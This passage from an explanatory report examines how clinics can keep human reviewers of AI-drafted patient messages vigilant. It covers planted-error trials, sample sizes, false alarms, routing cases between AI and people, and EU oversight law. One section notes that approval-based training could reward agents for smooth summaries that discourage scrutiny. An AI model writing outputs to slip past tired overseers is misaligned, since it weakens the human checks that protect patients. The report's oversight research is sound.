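There is less public evidence that planting threats makes screeners better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But American performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how much the system helps there.

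### Why people miss rare errors

The laboratory case for planting targets starts with the low-prevalence effect, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured with an artificial baggage task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). *Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich, Kunar and colleagues, 2008) reports that when targets were rare, people missed them about four times as often and answered "nothing there" faster.

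Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal queue of a hospital's breast screening service. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the service had missed.

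The two readings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the second, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect patients. Evans and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, since people should try harder when their decisions affect patients.

When targets are rare, people seem mainly to demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion for reporting a target became much stricter when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

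Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. The disagreement matters because a reminder might bring back a reviewer whose mind has wandered, but it gives a reviewer who has learned that errors are rare no reason to expect more of them. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe argues that people have little voluntary control over this habit, and that telling oneself a rare target is important does not overcome it.

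### Raising the number of targets

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right improved detection. False alarms rose as well. Chen and Howe (2016) say in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the effect of such bursts wears off within a few dozen trials.

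Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar Ls. One block had 250 ordinary trials, 10% of them with a T. Another had the same mix plus 50 planted Ts. After each planted T, a red circle marked it for three seconds. Students found more of the ordinary Ts in the second block, and false alarms stayed rare. Scattering the targets worked about as well as showing them in a burst.

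In a later experiment, students looked for a T or an O, and the researchers varied which one they planted. The more often they planted a letter, the more its detection improved. When every planted target was a T, students got no better at finding Os. In a third experiment, overall detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often, which may explain why detection of that letter improved more.

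Chen and Howe tested a similar idea as a replacement for having two people read every mammogram. One person read each image, and the time saved went to planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People knew about the planted targets. When the simulated tumours were hard to tell from the background, people found more of them but raised almost three times as many false alarms, so they were no better at telling tumours from background. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 people, none of them radiologists, did the first readings, but the result suggests that planting can make people more suspicious without improving their judgement.

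Four planted errors a shift would do little to change a reviewer's expectations, because they would raise the share of wrong drafts only from 2% to about 4%. In Becker's first experiment, the planted letters raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% on the review desk, the clinic would have to plant about 61 wrong drafts among the 200 real ones. Reviewing them would take almost two and a half hours, at 2.4 minutes each. For most clinics, planted errors are therefore more realistic for testing reviewers than for keeping them vigilant.

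### Planting errors at the review desk

The best planted errors are mistakes the AI has made, taken from drafts that reviewers corrected, complaints from patients and pharmacists, and rereadings of approved drafts. A test set made only from errors that reviewers caught would be too easy. Evans and colleagues included mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. The set should also include omissions and a mixture of error types, because Becker's students improved only on the kinds of error the researchers planted.

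To protect patients, each planted draft should answer a copy of the original message, assigned to an invented patient with an invented record. Evans and colleagues made up names, dates of birth and identification numbers, and kept the test readings out of official reports. Putting a mistake into a reply to a real patient would be riskier, because a software fault could send it. The software should withdraw a planted draft whatever the reviewer decides, and the clinic should test that before the trial starts.

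To make the planted errors about equally hard to catch with and without reminders, the clinic can first have a few colleagues outside the trial review the set. It then pairs errors that those colleagues caught about equally often and uses one from each pair with reminders and the other without. No reviewer should see the same planted draft twice, and the clinic should replace any error that almost everyone catches. Planted drafts should also pass through the same error detector as real ones, because a missing alert could reveal that a draft was planted.

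To test what happens after an early error, every trial shift needs one that the reviewer learns about. The clinic can plant a wrong draft among the first 20 and show her the correction as soon as she has decided, whether or not she caught it. It can then test her with four more planted errors, at about 12, 40 and 90 drafts after the first and among the last 20 of the shift. A reviewer in the reminder group will have had her first reminder by the twelfth draft after the first error. The clinic can move each error a few drafts either way, and plant three later errors on some days and five on others, to stop her from working out when the tests are over.

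Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and the screeners in Buser's study also knew that targets were planted. Reviewers should know that errors are planted, roughly how many to expect and who sees the results, but not where the errors are.

During a trial, the four test errors should stay secret until the end of the shift, because revealing one would act as another prompt. When the reviewer rejects one, the software can accept the rejection with one click and remove the draft without revealing that it was a test. At the end of the shift, she sees all four errors with their corrections. After the trial, she can learn about each miss immediately. In Becker's fourth experiment, students got better at finding the letter that was planted less often only when they received feedback.

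Feedback should cover only errors. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every item whether they had been right, probably because most of those messages confirmed that no target was there. Showing reviewers a green tick after each correct approval, 196 times a shift, could have the same effect.

### How many planted errors a trial needs

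Suppose reviewers catch 15% of planted errors without reminders, and the clinic wants to detect a rise to 30%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference in either direction when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The number of planted errors needed in each arm of the trial is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The bracket is 0.1275 + 0.21 = 0.3375, and the squared difference is 0.0225, which gives about 118 errors per arm. At four a shift, that is 30 shifts with reminders and 30 without.

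Results for the four errors in a shift are not fully independent, because a tired reviewer may miss them all. If the correlation within a shift is 0.1, the number of errors needed rises by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3, to 154 errors or 39 shifts per arm. Detecting smaller improvements takes far longer trials.

| Catch rate without and with prompts | Planted errors per arm | Shifts per arm, independent errors | Shifts per arm, correlation 0.1 |
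|---|---|---|---|
| 33% and 67% | 32 | 8 | 11 |
| 15% and 30% | 118 | 30 | 39 |
| 15% and 25% | 248 | 62 | 81 |
| 15% and 20% | 903 | 226 | 294 |

The top row shows the hypothetical gain from asking reviewers two questions about each patient, which a small clinic could test within weeks. The gain from simple banners may well be closer to those in the bottom rows, which a single clinic would struggle to measure. Even a trial with 118 errors per arm that found rates of exactly 15% and 30% would leave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25 percentage points for the improvement.

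The figures combine all four positions in the shift. To test whether reminders still help in the last 20 drafts, a clinic would need 118 shifts per arm, because each shift has only one planted error in those drafts. This question is more relevant, but several clinics would probably have to share their data to answer it.

Reviewers differ in skill, so each should work both with and without reminders, in blocks of weeks whose order the clinic randomizes. Five reviewers would each need eight shifts with reminders and eight without. If the clinic leaves out the first week of each block, when a banner is still new, the trial takes just over five weeks.

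A reviewer would see about 130 planted drafts in that time, including the early ones she learns about. If five reviewers each catch 15% of the 4 real errors in a shift, together they find three a day. Collecting 130 of these errors would take about nine weeks, so the clinic should start collecting them before it designs the trial.

These numbers are large enough to compare reminders with no reminders, but too small to rank reviewers. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the formula they used, 40 images, the total after ten shifts, would give a reliability of about 0.48, so roughly half of the variation between reviewers would be noise. For decisions with consequences for an individual, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average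 of 214 images.

### Needless rejections, time and staying power

A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore recommends recording false alarms as well as misses. To measure false alarms, a colleague can reread the drafts that reviewers reject and count the good ones.

Suppose reminders raise the catch rate from 15% to 30%, but also raise the share of good drafts wrongly rejected from 1% to 3%. Sensitivity (d′) barely changes, from 1.29 to 1.36, so the reviewer has mainly become readier to object. She catches 0.6 more real errors a shift and rejects about four more good drafts. If each rejected draft takes three minutes to rewrite, that is about 20 minutes of rewriting for every extra error caught. Twenty minutes is little time to spend catching a missed blood clot but a lot for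 a clumsy greeting, so the clinic should count the gains separately by severity.

A trial this small can't show whether d′ has improved. Gan and Gan calculate that in their example, with 100 error cases and 100 clean ones, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, which is several times the difference here. The clinic can still decide by weighing how bad each kind of mistake is.

Reviewers spend extra time reading the prompts, rewriting good drafts and reviewing the planted ones. Five planted drafts per shift take about 12 minutes, or 2.5% of the shift, on top of the time the alert budget allows for prompts. The clinic should compare total minutes per real draft in the two arms, since reviewers may hurry to make up the time.

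A five-week trial can't show whether reviewers will still respond to the reminders in the autumn. Workplace studies can run longer. CASRA (2023), for example, reports a four-month field study of how long screeners can inspect X-ray images without a break. If the short trial favours reminders, the clinic can leave them on, keep planting errors, and switch the reminders off again for two weeks in the third month. With five reviewers, that gives 50 shifts without reminders to compare with the 50 before. If the catch rate doesn't fall, either the reminders have stopped working or reviewers have kept the habit without them. Leaving the reminders off for longer would help to show which explanation is right.

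### Errors nobody planted, extra work and surveillance

Planted errors test only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error in the set, as Gan and Gan point out. A high score on wrong doses is little evidence that a reviewer will catch a kind of mistake the AI has never made before. Reviewers also seem more likely to miss a rare kind of error even when errors overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

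Planting could make this worse by drawing attention to familiar mistakes, just as the students' eyes were drawn towards the common letter. But it may also help reviewers find similar errors. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe's group in which people found more of a rare tool when another tool appeared often. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Nobody has established which mistakes in AI prose are similar enough for this to work.

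A clinic can test this by holding back one kind of error until the last weeks. If reviewers catch it much less often than equally difficult errors of the familiar kinds, the practice has mostly helped with those. The clinic should also have a colleague reread some approved drafts. If reviewers catch 15% of real errors, 500 approved drafts will contain about eight or nine that they missed. The clinic can add any new kinds to the next set of planted errors. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends planting errors and auditing the ones that reviewers miss.

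Planted errors can also create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once they learn that it has no planted image. They consider covert tests a necessary addition. A reviewer who suspects a draft and then learns that it wasn't planted needs to know that it may still be wrong, which a message like "not a test" doesn't make clear.

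The extra work is easier to limit. After the trial, a clinic could plant one or two errors per reviewer each shift instead of five, which would take two to five minutes. A team of five would still get 100 to 200 planted errors a month, enough to notice a large fall in its catch rate.

Surveillance is a more serious objection, because the records used to test reminders can also be used against reviewers. European rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. A reviewer who fears for her job may reject good drafts to be safe, or spend the shift guessing which ones are tests. Coney suggests giving the whole team its results anonymously. A clinic needs only the team's totals to measure how well its reminders work, so it can promise in writing not to discipline reviewers over their individual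 scores, and let each reviewer see her own.

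## When reminders are not enough: changing the review work

If a trial with planted errors shows that carefully designed reminders barely raised the catch rate, more reminders are unlikely to help. The clinic then has to change the review work itself, including how many drafts reach a reviewer, what she sees first, how long she reads and who else checks.

### Signs that prompts are the wrong remedy

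A prompt can help only a reviewer who would find the error if she looked for it. A clinic can test this by returning the drafts whose planted errors she missed and telling her that each contains an error. If she now finds it quickly, her attention had lapsed, and prompts might prevent that. If she still can't find it, she needs better information or training, or someone else should review that kind of draft.

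Dissanayake and colleagues studied where checking failed among 36 programmers. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, the programmer did some checking beyond the required automatic test, so a reminder to check would have added little. In 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 it produced evidence that could expose the defect, but the programmer misread it in five of those. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

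When a clinic exceeds its alert budget every shift, the AI is often making too many mistakes. If 10% of drafts were wrong instead of 2%, the broad setting would flag 36 drafts a shift, which is over the limit of 32 prompts even without the periodic ones. The narrow setting would flag only 14 but leave 8 wrong drafts unflagged. In that case, the clinic should stop using the AI for the messages it handles worst until someone has fixed the fault.

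Reviewers may also lack what they need to do the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own state (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job well. A reminder can affect at most the last two.

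In a set of workshops, four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred checking borderline cases or the kinds of answers the AI tended to misjudge.

Lack of authority is harder to spot, because the reviewer appears to be in charge. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A reviewer is in this position if she can edit a draft but can't hold it for a doctor, or if her manager judges her by how many drafts she clears. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when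 the AI's output is approved.

### Checking less on purpose

Some reviewers know they are checking less. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said he used AI output directly only when the task was unimportant. Another knew he was not evaluating the AI's work and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

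A reminder gives no new information to reviewers who skim because they are short of time. If a clinic gives a reviewer 200 drafts and too little time to check them all carefully, it is sensible for her to ration her attention. It is better for the clinic to decide which drafts get a light check than to leave each reviewer to guess.

Other interviewees noticed the lapse only afterwards. One said an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". The programming experiment suggests that this kind of alertness is brief. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

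The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained significant after adjusting for difficulty. This is still the most direct evidence on what happens to people reviewing AI output after an error, and it looks more like the drivers' quick relapse than the spacecraft students' lasting care. Each task took several minutes, about as long as reviewing a few drafts, which supports giving the first prompt after a known error near the early end of the five-to-ten-draft range.

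Showing people their results may work better than reminding them. Halfway through, the researchers showed the programmers how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Everyone saw their results, so there was no comparison group, and practice may explain part of the gain.

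### Sending people fewer drafts

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested which cases an AI should decide alone. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 70% of the statements marked 0.7 were true.

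In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. They were less accurate than the AI alone when it was confident, and they were right 62% of the time when it put the chance at 50%.

The researchers worked out from these results that the AI should decide when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69 and people should judge the rest. They then tested this arrangement against others with new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those nobody read.

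| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, and people judge the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, and people judge the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

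Dividing the cases improved accuracy and cut people's time by more than half. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases made no significant difference.

The participants overruled the AI too often, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. They also put less effort into confident cases, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this did little damage, whereas correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A prompt to try harder on confident cases would therefore probably have gained little. Professionals may behave differently, since an earlier study of radiologists found that they gave the AI too little weight but judged their own ability about right.

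When the AI is more accurate, fewer cases may need to go to people. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access. The researchers estimated that the best arrangement would send 13.9% of cases to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. If people judged every case after seeing Sol's assessment, they predicted, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions are based on how people responded to GPT-4o, with no new human experiment.

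A review desk differs from the experiment, which counted every mistake equally and used statements that were either true or false. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could calibrate the AI against them. Confidence scores for free text are often less useful, but the principle can still apply to the error detector.

On the broad setting, one unflagged draft in 442 is wrong. A reviewer who catches a third of errors would have to read about 1,300 unflagged drafts to catch one error, which would take 53 hours at 2.4 minutes each. This is worthwhile only if the error would do more harm than the loss of those hours. Messages about chest pain or breathlessness should therefore always go to a person, while appointment confirmations could go out without review.

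These figures depend heavily on the detector. If it flagged only 60% of wrong drafts and still gave as many false alerts, catching one unflagged error would take 13 hours of review. A clinic should test its detector on old drafts before letting new drafts go out unread.

If the reviewer read only the 23 flagged drafts and still caught a third of the wrong ones, she would stop 1.2 wrong drafts a shift, compared with 1.3 when she reads all 200. She might well do better, because 16% of her drafts would be wrong instead of 2%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. She could spend ten minutes on each draft and finish in under four hours. In Dissanayake's study, programmers who recognised a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of the extra time went on fixing the defect.

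The drawback is that nobody sees the errors in the other 177 drafts or notices if the AI gets worse. A colleague could spend 48 minutes each shift rereading 20 of them. Over 22 shifts, that sample would normally contain one wrong draft. If the error rate among unflagged drafts rose to 5%, it would contain 22, and a reader who caught a third of them would find about seven.

### Letting software check first

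Automatic checks can take over the parts of a review that don't need judgement, such as comparing a dose with the record. The strongest evidence for them in AI oversight is that Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's test.

Checks can also reassure people too much. Dissanayake and colleagues told the programmers in their study that the automatic test covered only basic functions, but one said afterwards that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." The researchers suggest that software should show which requirements it has not tested, though they did not try this. A reviewer's status line could read "Dose matches record. Not checked: urgent symptoms, current guidance."

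Running software checks first also leaves reviewers with the errors that software can't find, which are often the hard ones. Reviewers may then catch a smaller share of the errors they see, even as fewer errors reach patients, so the clinic should track both their catch rate and the number of errors that reach patients.

### Judging first and reading twice

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' meal-planning experiment. Agarwal's results suggest this reduces accuracy only slightly on uncertain cases, since people who never saw the AI's probability did almost as well as those who did. But the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study also answered first, and they still sometimes switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

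The larger drawback is time, because drafting a full reply before reading the AI's would use up the time that AI saves. Asking the reviewer only how soon the patient needs care takes seconds, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that a judgement recorded first can also be audited later. A colleague could then start with the drafts on which the reviewer and the AI disagreed.

A second reviewer can help only if they judge the drafts independently of the first. If two reviewers each independently catch a third of errors, together they catch 56%. A second reviewer who read all 200 drafts would stop 0.9 more errors a shift and add eight hours of work. Reading only the 23 flagged drafts would stop 0.8 more errors and add 56 minutes.

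Real readers are less independent than this. In Dissanayake's study, 75% of programmers fixed the easiest hidden defect and 8% fixed the hardest. At those rates, two readers would together catch about 94% of errors as easy as the first defect and 15% of errors as hard as the second. They may also share the habit of expecting no errors. Wolfe's group found that having two people search together did not cure the low-prevalence effect. The second reader should not see the first one's decision, because it gives them another answer to anchor on.

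### Shorter blocks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts that spread high-stakes oversight over several people, and rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted work. To support rotation, they cite a 1996 flight simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people who took a monitoring task back from the automation for ten minutes caught more of its failures afterwards.

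A three-minute break every half hour would take 45 minutes of an eight-hour shift, more time than the alert budget allows for prompts. Breaks can restore only the attention lost over long sessions, so shorter review blocks help most where catch rates start high and then fall. The catch rates of Anthropic's testers did not follow that pattern.

Rotating reviewers into unassisted work also maintains the skills they need for reviewing. If a reply takes five minutes to write and 2.4 to review, writing 20 of the 200 replies without AI would add 52 minutes a shift. The rotation has to include difficult messages, because practice on appointment confirmations won't help reviewers recognise the symptoms of a blood clot.

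### Which remedies researchers have tested

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper. Mitchell and colleagues did not test their remedies and call for others to do so. Much of the evidence comes from other settings.

| Remedy they propose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Give your own view first, or choose when to see the AI's answer | Similar steps reduced over-reliance on AI advice about meals |
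| Answer questions about the AI's reasoning | No clear gain over a "Proceed" button when people reviewed AI plans |
| Approve risky actions before the agent takes them | Testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Run automatic checks alongside people | A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands |
| Take breaks | Rest helped in short laboratory tasks |
| Rotate between tasks | It helped people monitor a flight simulator |
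| Plant known errors | It measures airport screeners' performance, with less public evidence that it improves it |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Track whether the agent's style gets easier to skim as reviewers tire | New proposal, untested |

Mitchell and colleagues believe no single remedy is enough and recommend using several together. Nobody appears to have tested such a combination on people who oversee AI agents.

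### Should routine approvals go to machines?

Anthropic has moved most routine approvals for its coding agent to a classifier. Cyprus Mail reports that IDC, a market research firm, expects businesses to make a similar change. In IDC's survey, 70% to 74% of finance and accounting respondents, depending on the task, either reviewed only exceptions or kept people in most decisions. IDC warns that such checks can give a false sense of security, because staff who face too many decisions miss things and staff who see few problems stop looking. It wants people to design, monitor and improve the process instead of checking each transaction.

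Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who no longer do the work themselves will be less prepared to step in when AI fails. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare case when it fails. They add that developers may use approvals to train AI agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for writing smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny.

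Their evidence for skill loss includes research reviews, people's own reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. One of Dissanayake's interviewees also said that her coding skills were "getting rusty". Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that they must authorise. This difference is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

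Supporters of automation can answer that clicking "approve" by habit doesn't maintain people's skills either. Dissanayake's interviewees described long sessions with an agent in which they typed little more than "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

The two sides partly agree, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks and limits within which an agent may act without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement. If people spend the time this frees on hard cases and some unassisted work, they probably get better practice than they did from routine approvals. If the organisation cuts their hours instead, Bainbridge's warning fully applies. No study has followed reviewers under both arrangements for long enough to show how their skills change.

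When one person signs off on every draft, it is easy to see who let an error through, but she may have had no realistic chance of catching it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people follow the system's behaviour over time and recalibrate or redesign it. A clinic that lets some drafts go out unread could name a doctor to choose which kinds, set the thresholds and read the monthly sample. She would then be accountable for decisions that she had the time and authority to make.

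### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, override it and intervene, as appropriate and proportionate.

The article does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

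Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the duty on providers and so neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to enable awareness. Organisations that use high-risk systems have a duty too, to ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

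Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules a few days earlier. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates do not depend on when technical standards are ready. Outside the public sector, a system already on the market by the relevant date will come under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A tool that drafts replies to patients would fall under the 2028 date if it counts as a high-risk medical device.
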